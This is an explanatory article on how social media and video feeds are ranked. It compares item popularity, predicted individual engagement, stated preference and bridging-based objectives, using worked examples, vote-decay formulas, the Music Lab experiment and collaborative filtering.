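# Individual preference and aggregate engagement as objectives for ranking content

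## How a feed is ranked and what its objective can be

Social networks, video sites and news apps hold far more posts than any visitor has time to look at. Software called a recommender system picks some of them and puts them in order, and the resulting list is the visitor's feed. The *ranking objective* is the quantity the system tries to make as large as possible when it orders posts. It could be the number of clicks a post gets from all visitors, the chance that this particular visitor will click on it, the chance that this visitor would call it worth reading, or the approval it gets from people who usually disagree with one another. These are all plausible ways to find good posts, but each can put a different post at the top of the feed.

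The first social media feeds did not use prediction. A *reverse-chronological feed* shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, so anyone can see why a given post is there. According to Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms*, this design scales poorly because the newest post is less likely to be the most interesting one as the volume of posts outgrows users' free time, and because people who want an audience post excessively to stay at the top. Facebook still offers a reverse-chronological feed as an option in a separate tab. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, note that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user.

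### From a pool of posts to an ordered feed

Ranked feeds are more complex. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together their common design from company blog posts, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents. Platforms' later publications match it well.

The system first gathers candidate posts. The main feed on X gathers about 1,700, according to Bekavac and Mayer, who audited the code that the company released in 2025. Some come from accounts the user follows, and models of the user's interests find the rest. LinkedIn starts with more posts. *Connected Content Retriever* (2026) describes a small model that scores tens of thousands per request within 120 milliseconds. Platforms work in stages because they need to respond quickly. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) points out that a method that takes minutes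 to return an answer is useless to someone on a phone, so companies run fast models over many posts and slower models over few. Engineers sometimes train the fast model to imitate the slower one. The objective therefore already affects the choice of candidates, since a post that the fast model rates poorly never reaches the main ranking.

Next, the system predicts how the user would react to each candidate. X's model produces fifteen probabilities per post, including the chance of a like, a reply, a follow, a block and a report, according to the description published with its code (X, 2026). Facebook uses more than 100 prediction models, according to Meta's transparency pages. Engineers train such models on records of users' past behavior, aiming to make the predictions accurate.

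The system then has to turn many predictions into one number per post. The formula that does this is the *value function* (some companies call it a value model), and its core is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = w₁p₁(u, i) + w₂p₂(u, i) + … + wₙpₙ(u, i)

Here p₁(u, i) is the estimated probability that user u takes one kind of action on item i, such as liking it, p₂(u, i) is the same for a second kind, such as replying, and each w is a weight that sets how much that kind of action is worth. Some predictions are amounts rather than probabilities, such as expected seconds of viewing. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this sum as the way Instagram scores its feed, though the live version also multiplies some groups of terms together. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the same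 sequence of retrieving, predicting and weighting for LinkedIn's feed.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes predicting how users would react, which is a forecasting task, from setting what each reaction is worth, which is a judgment by the platform. Forecasts can be checked against data on what users did. Somebody has to decide what the score is for before data can show how many likes a reply is worth. Adding the weighted predictions together also makes reactions exchangeable. If a reply weighs ten times as much as a like, a post that is 5 percentage points less likely to get a reply keeps the same score if it is 50 percentage points more likely to get a like.

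Weights can be negative, as they are on X for blocks, mutes and reports. Most platforms also add terms that have nothing to do with the viewer, such as a penalty for a post that looks like spam, which extends the formula to

score(u, i) = Σ wⱼpⱼ(u, i) + Σ vₖqₖ(i)

where each q is a rating of the item alone and each v is its weight. Thorburn and colleagues conclude that no real platform ranks purely by engagement, and the second sum is the main reason.

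Platforms filter posts both before and after scoring them. X first removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked. After scoring, it removes posts its systems have flagged as spam, violence or gore. Platforms usually also reorder the scored posts, because the value function scores each post by itself and posts about one infuriating news story could otherwise fill the top of the feed. X, for example, lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already has a place in the feed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) gives a business reason for such adjustments: repetitive content may engage people for a while and then spoil the experience. Advertisements are added last.

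### What a platform can measure

Companies use different terms for these signals. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) has the most useful set. It summarizes a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms.

*Engagement* is any recorded action on an item, such as a click, like, reply, share or time spent watching. The definition doesn't depend on what the person felt, so furious and delighted replies both count. *Item popularity* is the total engagement an item has received from all users. *Platform-wide engagement* is the total across all users and all items, and a company can use it as a goal. *Predicted individual engagement* is the estimated probability or amount of engagement by one user with one item. These estimates are the p's in the value function.

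*Retention* is whether users keep coming back, which platforms measure by daily active users or sessions. It describes a user's habits rather than any single post, so it is hard to rank posts by it, even when a company cares about it.

A *quality score* is a rating of an item, such as its reliability or likelihood of being spam, that does not depend on who is viewing it. Paid raters assign some of these scores, classifiers trained on human labels assign others, and a few come from rules that engineers write.

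An *item-level survey* asks a sample of users about one item they have just seen. Facebook and Instagram have both asked, "Is this post worth your time?" Few people answer, so platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have said, just as they predict clicks. A *user control* is a setting that lets people change what their feed shows them, such as following, blocking, muting a word or choosing "see less like this". Cunningham and colleagues count the like button as engagement rather than a control, partly because other users can see a like. Surveys and controls differ mostly in whose opinions they capture, because the platform picks survey respondents at random, while controls (and engagement) over-represent people who press buttons a lot.

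### Whose response, and what counts as one

Debates about feeds often conflate whose response counts with what counts as a response. The response could be that of the person looking at the screen or that of everyone. It could also be behaviour, meaning what people do when shown a post, or considered approval, meaning what they would say on reflection. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* (2025) defines long-term user value by people's "deliberative, forward-looking" preferences, which is close to considered approval. Economists have older terms for the distinction between behaviour and considered approval. A *revealed preference* is what someone is inferred to want from their behaviour, while a *stated preference* is what they say they want when asked or when setting a control.

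The complaint that a feed is "just a popularity contest" is about the first question, and the complaint that it shows people junk they regret is about the second. A platform can fix either problem without fixing the other. Combining the answers to the two questions gives four objectives.

| Objective | Whose response | What counts | Score of post i for user u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item popularity | Everyone's | Behaviour | Clicks on i, added up over all users |
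| Predicted individual engagement | One person's | Behaviour | Probability that u clicks on i |
| Stated preference | One person's | Considered approval | Probability that u approves of i |
| Bridging-based ranking | Everyone's | Considered approval | Approval of i among people who usually disagree |

*Bridging-based ranking* favours items approved of by people who usually disagree. In practice, approval is not fully separate from engagement here, because some platforms treat likes and other engagement from a varied audience as a sign of approval.

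An invented example shows how much the four objectives can differ. A platform has three users, who usually disagree with each other, and four posts called P, Q, R and S. For each user and post, it has estimated the probability that the user would click and the probability that the user, if asked afterwards, would approve of the post. A post's expected clicks stand in for item popularity, and the lowest of its three approval probabilities stands in for bridging.

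| Post | Clicks: users 1, 2, 3 | Total clicks | Approval: users 1, 2, 3 | Lowest approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | **2.3** | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Q | **0.8**, 0.1, 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 |
| R | 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.9 | **0.9**, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1 |
| S | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | **0.6** |

The item user 1 sees first depends on the objective. Ranking by total clicks puts P first, because the other two users are very likely to click on it. Ranking by user 1's own click probability puts Q first, ranking by user 1's own approval puts R first, and ranking items by their lowest approval from any user puts S first. Personalising the feed by replacing P with Q lowers user 1's considered approval of the top item from 0.3 to 0.2. The two items user 1 is most likely to click on, Q and P, are the two they approve of least.

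Ranking by minimum approval is a choice, and ranking by total approval can give a different result. In this example S happens to win on the total too, with 1.9 against 1.3 for R. But a fifth post with approval of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1 would beat S on the total and fall far below it on the minimum, because one of the three users strongly dislikes it.

A real value function can mix the objectives. Meta, for example, combines predicted answers to the "worth your time" survey with predicted comments and shares. Suppose the platform ranks user 1's posts by click probability plus λ times approval probability. Q then scores 0.8 + 0.2λ and R scores 0.4 + 0.9λ, so Q leads when λ is below about 0.57 and R leads when it is above. No positive weights can put S first, because user 1 is more likely both to click on R and to approve of it. Ranking S first would require information about the other two users.

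A platform can use a post's popularity to rank a feed without making aggregate engagement its objective. Hertel and colleagues found that LinkedIn's predictions for individual members improve when the model includes how popular a post already is. The model uses other people's behaviour to predict what one member will do, and the objective is still that member's own response.

### Four levels at which a platform maximises something

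"The platform maximises engagement" can mean at least four things, which Cunningham and colleagues separate by level. The top level is the company goal, such as daily active users or revenue. Below it are the goals of individual teams, typically over six to twelve months. A team measures its progress against a *holdout*, a group of users kept on an older or simpler system for a long time so that the effects of all the changes since then become visible. The third level is the launch test, an experiment of a week or two that informs the decision whether to launch a new feature. The lowest level is the value function, which uses quantities like the probability that a specific user clicks on a specific item.

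Instagram shows how the levels connect. Its value function adds up predictions about a single viewer, using weights found by an automated search for values that improve a few company-level metrics. Whoever chose those metrics therefore indirectly decided what a like is worth. Engineers then test each new term in the formula on live traffic, and they usually care most about its effect on sessions. Chen and colleagues prefer sessions because each one is a separate decision to come back, which makes the number hard to inflate by reshuffling posts. There are exceptions, such as a term that went live because it raised interest in posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, even though it cut time spent in the feed by 0.118%.

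A ranking term that increases time spent may not keep increasing sessions. Another Instagram term rewards posts that the model expects to hold this viewer for longer than they hold people on average. Instagram launched it on the basis of a 0.066% gain in sessions. After eight weeks of further tuning to the rest of the formula, a new experiment found that the term added only 0.009% to sessions, too little to distinguish from zero, but still added about 0.2% to time spent. This is a good argument for long holdouts, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* calls on platforms to run them for at least 12 months. It also calls on companies to publish both their value-function weights and the metrics by which they judge product teams, which seems right, since the weights alone do not show what a company chose them to achieve.

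The levels also explain how a feed can score posts separately for each user and still serve a platform-wide total. In the three-user example, suppose the company wants as many clicks as possible and shows each person one post. Showing everyone the most popular post, P, yields 2.3 expected clicks. Showing each user the post they are most likely to click gives Q to user 1 and P to the others, for 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.6. Personal ranking collects more clicks because the total is the sum of each user's expected clicks, so it is largest when each user's part is largest. The calculation leaves out user 1's probability of approving of Q, which is only 0.2.

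The split into separate parts holds only if one user's feed doesn't affect anyone else, and on a social network it does. Platforms therefore include some of these effects in the personal score. Meta lists predictions of how many more comments a post will get if the viewer comments on it or shares it, and of whether the viewer's reaction will encourage the owner of a Facebook page to post more. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) describes a LinkedIn system that ranks partly by how feedback would affect the creator, in order to increase future posting.

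An objective can thus have a *selection effect*, changing which existing items people see, and a *supply effect*, changing which items people produce. Ordinary launch tests can barely detect supply effects, because viewers in both test groups draw on the same pool of posts. Cunningham and colleagues caution that even the experiments that kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for years measured only the effects on viewers and did not estimate the effects on people who write posts.

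## Ranking by what is popular with everyone

A newspaper's "most read" box, which lists the articles with the most clicks over some recent period, is about the purest case of ranking by item popularity. Trending lists also rank by popularity but use more inputs. YouTube publishes trending charts for music videos, film trailers and games, refreshes them roughly every 30 minutes and shows the same chart to every viewer in a country. The charts factor in total views, how fast views are growing, the video's age and how it compares with other recent uploads from the same channel, so the most-viewed video of the day may not come first.

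Old items have had longer to collect clicks than new ones, so a site that ranked by raw totals would show the same front page for months. Sites where users vote on posts solve this by weighing a post's votes against its age.

### Vote-and-decay formulas

Reddit, a site made up of user-run discussion communities, built its front page on a "hot" score. Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, sets out the formula. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes it comes to

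hot = log₁₀(U − D) + t / 45,000

where U is the number of upvotes, D the number of downvotes, and t the number of seconds between a fixed moment in December 2005 and the time of posting. A post's score doesn't fall as it ages. Newer posts simply start from a higher number.

The logarithm goes up by 1 each time the net votes multiply by ten, and the second term goes up by 1 every 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours. Ten times the votes therefore offsets 12.5 hours of age. For example, a post from noon with 1,000 net votes ties with a post from 12:30 that night with 100, and with a post from 1 p.m. the next day with 10. Doubling the votes offsets about 3 hours and 45 minutes of age.

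Hacker News, a link-sharing site for programmers, divides instead of adding. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) takes the rule from source code that the site's makers released:

score = (V − 1)^0.8 / (h + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Here V is the number of votes and h the age in hours. Because the exponent on time is larger than the exponent on votes, every story eventually falls in the ranking. A ten-hour-old story with 100 votes and no penalties scores 99^0.8 / 12^1.8, or about 0.45. A one-hour-old story with 6 votes scores 5^0.8 / 3^1.8, or about 0.50, and ranks above it.

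The 2009 code also penalizes stories that have more than 20 comments and more comments than votes. It multiplies a story's score by the square of its ratio of votes to comments, so 50 votes and 100 comments cut the score to a quarter. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) gives the same basic formula, but with the penalty for controversy starting at 40 comments. The live site may have changed again since.

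Other sites use variants. Lobsters, another programmers' site, weighs the logarithm of votes against age much as Reddit's formula does, according to Raykar (2026). Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, divides a logarithm of votes by a power of age. According to its documentation, the logarithm counters the snowballing of votes. It stops a runaway post from staying on top for days, but it also makes the first ten votes worth as much as the next ninety, which gives a lot of power to whoever votes in the first few minutes.

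### Votes as evidence of quality

The case for popularity is that each vote is a small piece of evidence about whether an item is good, and that many small pieces add up. Miller turns this into a derivation. Suppose that votes show how likely a reader is to like a post, and estimate that chance as (U + 1)/(U + D + 2). Suppose also that readers come back at random times, so the chance that a reader hasn't yet seen a post that is s seconds old is e^(−λs), where 1/λ is the average time between visits. Count a new post the reader likes as +1, a new post the reader dislikes as −1, and a post the reader has already seen as 0. The expected value of showing the post is then

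(U − D)/(U + D + 2) × e^(−λs)

Taking logarithms, which leaves the order unchanged, gives

ln(U − D) − ln(U + D + 2) − λs

The first and last terms are Reddit's formula, tuned for someone who visits every 5.43 hours. Reddit leaves out the middle term, which divides by the number of votes. Its formula therefore ranks a post with 1,000 upvotes and 600 downvotes above one of the same age with 300 upvotes and 10 downvotes, because 400 net upvotes is more than 290. Including the middle term reverses the order, with the second post scoring 0.93 and the first 0.25. Miller is cautious about this fix because the model treats every liked post as equally valuable and would move exceptional ones down the ranking too quickly.

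The statistical argument is strong when its assumptions hold. If 1,000 people each judge two posts independently, and 40% of people like the first while 30% like the second, the posts will get about 400 and 300 likes. Chance typically shifts each total by about 15, so the first post will almost always get more likes.

But those 1,000 people have to see both posts and judge them without being swayed by earlier votes. Ranking by votes undermines both conditions. Early votes move a post up the page, where more people see it and vote for it, so a small early lead grows. Sociologists call this *cumulative advantage*.

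*Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that recent comments helped a post climb and stay longer on Reddit's r/popular, a feed that shows everyone the same posts in the same order, and that climbing brought more comments. The researchers recorded the feed's top 100 every two minutes for 11 months in 2022 and 2023 and analysed 10,000 posts. To estimate cause and effect, they compared posts that were similar in age, activity and other respects but differed in how many comments had just arrived or in whether they had just moved up. This matching can't rule out every outside cause, such as a news event that suddenly makes one post more interesting, and Reddit keeps the feed's current formula secret. Even so, r/popular seems to reward the same burst of comments that Hacker News can penalise.

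### The Music Lab experiment

Observing one website cannot show how much of a hit's success was luck, because there is only one outcome to observe. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this by running eight separate copies of the same music market. On their website, later known as Music Lab, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free.

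The researchers randomly assigned visitors to an independent condition or to one of eight "worlds". Visitors in the independent condition saw only the names of bands and songs, while those in a world also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with the same songs and zero downloads, so any difference between them beyond sampling noise had to come from people responding to one another.

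Salganik and colleagues ran two experiments, each with about 700 people in each world and about 1,400 in the independent group. In the first, 7,149 participants saw songs in a grid in random order, and those in the eight worlds also saw download counts beside the songs. In the second, 7,192 participants saw songs in a single column. For those in the worlds, the column was sorted by downloads, which made it close to a "most popular" list.

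They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs get equal downloads and close to 1 if one song gets them all. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) lists the values from the original data.

| | Gini, independent | Gini, with counts | Gap in share, independent | Gap in share, with counts |
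|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (random order) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Experiment 2 (sorted by downloads) | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.4 points | 1.27 points |

With 48 songs, the average share is only 2.1%, so a typical gap of 1.27 percentage points between two worlds is large.

A song's quality limited the effect of luck on its success, but only loosely. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's share of downloads in the independent condition. The best songs by this measure never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Rank was least predictable for songs of middling quality, while market share was least predictable for the best songs, because a good song might do respectably in one world and become a big hit in another.

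This definition of quality measures popularity among people who can't see each other's choices. It could therefore rate a song highly because many people download it, even if nobody values it. That problem looks minor here, because listeners were also much more likely to download songs with higher average star ratings (a correlation of 0.87).

A larger market reduces the role of luck much less when people influence each other's choices. Krumme and colleagues used a simulation fitted to the data to test whether 700 people per world was too few. In their model, the chance that a visitor tries a song depends on the appeal of its title, its place on the screen and its downloads so far. They ran it for 100,000 listens instead of the 2,500 in a typical world of the second experiment. Without social influence, unpredictability fell to about 1% of its earlier value, as expected when more independent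 choices are combined. With social influence, it fell only from about 0.012 to 0.0083, while the Gini coefficient rose to 0.69.

Downloads in the simulation still rose from about 39 to 51 per 100 listens, because popularity ranking gradually made better songs more visible. Such ranking can therefore improve the average choice and still be a poor guide to which songs deserve to be at the top.

Krumme and colleagues also found that download counts and screen position changed which songs people tried. Once people had listened to a song, other people's choices had no visible effect on whether they downloaded it. The median participant listened to only one song, so a song's success depended mostly on being tried at all.

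Later experiments have mostly had similar results. In *Leading the Herd astray*, a study with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the true popularity ranking and showed the false counts to new visitors. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), a review of this literature, adds that the distortion reduced total downloads. It also cites work by Hogg and Lerman in which position mattered twice as much as social influence, and one laboratory experiment that found no effect of social influence. That experiment took place under an experimenter's direct supervision, which is quite unlike browsing for music at home, but it is still a reason not to assume that the Music Lab effects would be the same size in other settings.

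### Ranking by rate instead of total

If people are good judges of what they have tried, a site can rank items by the fraction of people who saw each one and liked it, instead of by raw totals.

Theory supports ranking by something other than popularity. *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (2014) describes how unpredictable markets are inefficient, with some good products going unnoticed while weaker ones sell too much, and proposes a "performance ranking" as an alternative to sorting by popularity. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) analyses a market that orders products by quality. In that market, showing popularity always helps because it directs more people to the better products, and the market becomes predictable in the long run. It still converges on blockbusters, so sales remain unequal even when luck no longer decides which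 products succeed. The result also assumes that each product's quality is known, whereas a real site has to estimate it from a limited number of views.

An invented example shows why that is hard. Suppose readers, on average, like 3% of the posts they see. Post A has 300 likes from 10,000 views, post B has 12 likes from 200 views, and post C is new, with one like from one view. A common remedy for small samples is smoothing, or adding some imaginary views to each post, liked at the average rate, before calculating its score.

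| Post | Likes | Raw rate | With 10 added views | With 100 added views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **300** | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| B | 12 | 6.0% | 5.9% | **5.0%** |
| C | 1 | **100%** | **11.8%** | 4.0% |

Ranking by total likes puts A first, although A is average. Light smoothing puts C first because of one like. Heavy smoothing puts B first, which looks right, but a very good new post then needs many views before it can rise.

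A field trial is testing this trade-off on Bluesky, a social network where outside developers can build feeds. Gaffney and colleagues (2026) registered the design in *A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence*. It applies the logic of Music Lab to the Trending News feed run by the company Graze. About 9,000 expected users are assigned to nine groups of about 1,000, so that each of three ranking rules runs in three parallel worlds. One rule is close to the feed's existing rule, and the other two score posts by interactions per view, with lighter and heavier smoothing. Posts drop out after 48 hours, so the trial covers many short contests instead of one long one.

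The researchers will compare how concentrated attention is, how much a post's exposure differs between worlds under the same rule, and how good the top posts are. They estimate quality from the rate of likes and other positive interactions on a separate chronological feed, where the trending rules have no direct effect. Their central hypothesis is that rules that spread attention more evenly may also make outcomes more arbitrary. The registration scheduled the intervention for 23 June to 23 September 2026 and the end of the trial for March 2027, and it contains no results yet. Because the quality measure is again based on behaviour, even good results would not show whether people approve of the top posts on reflection.

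### What a single list does to minority tastes

A popularity list would serve some people badly even if all votes were independent and every item got the same number of views. Imagine a site with 600 football fans and 400 chess players, who each click on every post about their own subject and on nothing else. Every football post gets 600 clicks and every chess post gets 400. The list shows all the football posts before the first chess post, so the top of the page serves only the 60% of users who like football.

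Age decay only partly offsets this. If clicks are counted as votes in Reddit's formula, the chess post ranks level with a football post about 2.2 hours older. It can outrank football posts older than that, but if someone posts about football every ten minutes, chess never reaches the top.

Some sites have tried to stop busy communities from crowding out quieter ones. *mitodl's Sorting*, the documentation for MIT discussion software that draws on Reddit's code, describes a front page that normalises hot scores for this purpose. Small communities get some visibility, but everyone still sees the same page.

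Large platforms have recently been moving away from the single list. YouTube removed its general Trending page in July 2025 but kept its category charts. Android Authority (2025) reports that traffic to the page had declined for five years. Social Media Today quotes YouTube's explanation that one list of viral videos no longer captured trends that now belong to many separate fandoms. In December 2025, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that r/popular would stop being the default feed for new users (The Express Tribune, *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds*, 2025).

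Huffman's reason, given in Reddit's *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet*, is that r/popular shows what the most active users like, "which is not the same thing" as what is most popular on Reddit. In the football example the majority outvoted a minority, but here a small group of heavy voters can outvote a majority that mostly reads. Both faults are real, although both companies had an interest in finding fault with the shared list because they were promoting personalised feeds at the time.

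### How popularity returns in personalised feeds

Popularity still influences the ranking when a personal list replaces the shared one. *Popularity bias* is a recommender's tendency to favour popular items more than its users' tastes justify, and much of it comes from the models' training data.

Those records contain responses only to what the system showed, in the positions where it showed it. Consider two equally good articles that 10% of people click on when they notice them. The old system put the first at the top of the page, where 90% of visitors notice it, and the second further down, where 30% do. After 1,000 page loads, the first has 90 clicks and the second has 30. A model that assumes visitors notice both articles equally often will estimate that the first is three times as appealing and put it at the top again. Position also affected behavior in Music Lab's second experiment.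 Even in the independent condition, where the order was random and there were no download counts, people were more likely to try songs near the top of the column.

Having more data also helps popular videos. After 50,000 recorded responses to a video, a model can predict fairly well which kinds of people enjoy it. After five, its estimate for any viewer is close to the average for similar videos. An estimate near the average seldom puts a video at the top of a feed, so the video may never get the views that would show who likes it. This affects niche items most, since they have few fans and the average viewer really is uninterested. People with unusual tastes get worse recommendations for the same reason, as do new users, for whom the system has little data beyond what everyone else clicked on.

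These problems can arise even with a well-built model. Popularity helps predict what a given person will click, as LinkedIn found. The problems start when the model treats past exposure as evidence of appeal, or when the system never tests its low predictions by showing those items.

Engineers can estimate the effect of position separately and remove it before ranking. Gaffney and colleagues plan to check their quality scores this way, with a regression that accounts for a post's age, its position and the engagement it already has. A platform can also reserve some places for items it has little data on, though this lowers engagement in the short run. If familiar posts get clicks 10% of the time and untested ones 3%, giving one place in twenty to untested posts lowers total clicks by 3.5%. An ordinary launch test will show that loss immediately, while the benefit of finding a good niche post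 may take much longer to appear. Testing a new model against old logs takes fewer resources, but it can make the bias harder to see, because a model that repeats the old system's choices will look accurate on the data those choices produced.

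## Predicting what one person will engage with, from collaborative filtering to language models

A personalised feed requires an estimate of how each user will react to each post, but users haven't yet seen most of the posts. *Collaborative filtering* makes these estimates from other people's reactions, on the assumption that people who agreed about past items will agree about new ones.

### Collaborative filtering

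*GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) presented an early system of this kind for Usenet, a collection of online discussion groups. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5, and the software predicted how they would rate articles they had not read. An invented table with three viewers and four videos shows the method.

| | Bread | Knives | Drums | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? |
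| Bo | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Cy | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Over the first three videos, Ana's average rating is 3.33. Ana rated the bread video 1.67 above that average, the knife video 0.67 above it and the drum video 2.33 below it. Bo's ratings vary in much the same way (a correlation of 0.84), while Cy's are the exact reverse (a correlation of −1). Bo rated the soup video 1.33 above Bo's own average for the first three, and Cy rated it 1.67 below Cy's. The prediction starts from Ana's average and adds the other viewers' deviations, each weighted by its correlation with Ana:

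3.33 + (0.84 × 1.33 + (−1) × (−1.67)) / (0.84 + 1) ≈ 4.8

Cy's dislike of the soup video raises the prediction, because Cy tends to dislike what Ana likes. The calculation doesn't depend on what the videos are about, so the same code works for films, shoes or jokes. But it can't predict anything about a video that nobody has rated.

On a large site, almost every cell of the table is empty, and two users may have no rated item in common. Engineers therefore often train a model that represents each user and each item as a short list of numbers. The model predicts a rating by multiplying the user's list by the item's list entry by entry and adding the products. Training adjusts the lists to bring these predictions close to the known ratings. If Ana's list is (1.2, −0.8) and the soup video's is (0.9, 0.1), the predicted rating is 1.08 − 0.08 = 1.0, or one point above average.

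Star ratings are stated preferences, so these early systems predicted what people would say they liked. Platforms later turned to clicks and viewing records, which all users generate, whereas few people rate anything. Behaviour is harder to interpret. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, studied television viewing and pointed out that someone may skip a programme because they dislike it or have never heard of it, and may "watch" one because the set was still on that channel. Their model treated any viewing as a sign of preference, with more viewing giving higher confidence. This is a sensible way to handle the ambiguity, but the model now predicts what people do rather than what they say they like.

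### Many predictions and one score

Most ranking models today are neural networks that predict many actions at once. The network passes a user's recent history and information about a post through shared layers, then produces a separate output for each action. In training, the penalty for each output is −ln(p) if the user took the action and −ln(1 − p) if not, where p is the predicted probability. Predicting a like at 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.22 if the user likes the post and 1.61 if not. Sharing layers helps with rare actions such as reports, because the network can use what it has learned about users' interests from millions of likes.

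These penalties apply to overestimates as well as underestimates, so training doesn't push the model towards high engagement. The platform adds that push afterwards, when it multiplies the predictions by its weights and sorts posts by the total.

Twitter, now X, published such weights in 2023. The first version gave a reply a weight of 27, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Twitter soon replaced the figures, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. The largest weight in Social Media Today's list was 75, for a reply that the post's author then engages with.

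Suppose a user might see a friend's holiday photo (post A) or a provocative question (post B). The probabilities below are invented, and the table leaves out the formula's smaller terms.

| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 30% | 0.150 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 4% | 0.540 |
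| Reply the author engages with | 75 | 0.1% | 0.075 | 0.2% | 0.150 |
| Total | | | **0.380** | | **0.725** |

The formula weights a reply 27 times as heavily as a like, so the question scores almost twice as high as the photo, even though the user is six times as likely to like the photo. A furious reply also counts as much as a friendly one. Facebook similarly gave comments heavy weight in its ranking in 2018.

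### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Which action a system predicts matters as much as the weights. YouTube once recommended videos largely by how likely people were to click on them, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. During 2012 it moved its recommendations, and then its search results, towards *watch time*, the time people spend on a video after clicking.

Suppose 20% of the people shown a video with a misleading thumbnail click on it, and they watch for 30 seconds on average. A video with an honest thumbnail gets clicks from 8%, who watch for five minutes on average. Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first, but ranking by expected watch time puts the honest one first, because it averages 0.08 × 300 = 24 seconds per person shown, against 0.2 × 30 = 6 seconds for the misleading one.

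Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, recalled in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that views fell by 20% as soon as the company switched from optimizing for views to optimizing for watch time. A company that judged its launches by views would have abandoned the change. Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, later described a neural network that ranked videos by expected watch time for the same reason, which was that ranking by clicks tends to promote deceptive videos that people don't finish.

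Watch time is still a measure of engagement, and it is biased towards long videos. An hour-long video that people abandon after four minutes scores higher than a three-minute video that everyone watches to the end. YouTube had switched to measuring a behaviour that was harder to fake, but it still had no direct evidence of whether viewers thought their time was well spent.

### What language models change

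A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. In training, it learns a lot about what texts mean, and recommender engineers use this knowledge in several ways.

The simplest use of a language model in a recommender is to represent what a post is about. The model turns the post into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and posts on similar subjects get similar lists. Before anyone has reacted to a new post about sourdough, the system can match it to older posts about bread and try it on people who liked those. Collaborative filtering can't do this until people react to the new post. Embeddings matter most where new posts quickly replace old ones, because many posts there are already old by the time they have collected many reactions.

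A more ambitious method generates recommendations instead of scoring items. In *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval*, Rajput, Mehta and colleagues (2023) gave each item a short sequence of codes derived from its content, ordered from coarse to fine. The codes come from repeated rounding. Suppose an item's embedding is the single number 7.3, instead of hundreds of numbers, and the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10. The nearest entry is 5, which leaves 2.3. A second codebook contains −2, 0 and 2, and its nearest entry is 2, which leaves 0.3. The item's codes are therefore (5, 2). Three codes with a thousand options each give a billion possible sequences, and similar items often share their first codes.

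A user's history then becomes a string of codes, and a model can learn to continue it as a language model continues a sentence. Given the codes of the last hundred videos someone watched, it produces the codes of a video they are likely to watch next. The model can recommend from a catalogue of millions without scoring each item separately.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, runs a system of this type called OneRec. *OneRec Technical Report* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reads a user's history and generates the codes of videos to show, replacing the usual chain of separate retrieval and ranking models. Training the model to predict the next video teaches it only to imitate past behaviour, so the engineers added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates candidates and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Another network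 computes the score by combining predictions of the user's reactions. Kuaishou thus moved the value function from live ranking into training.

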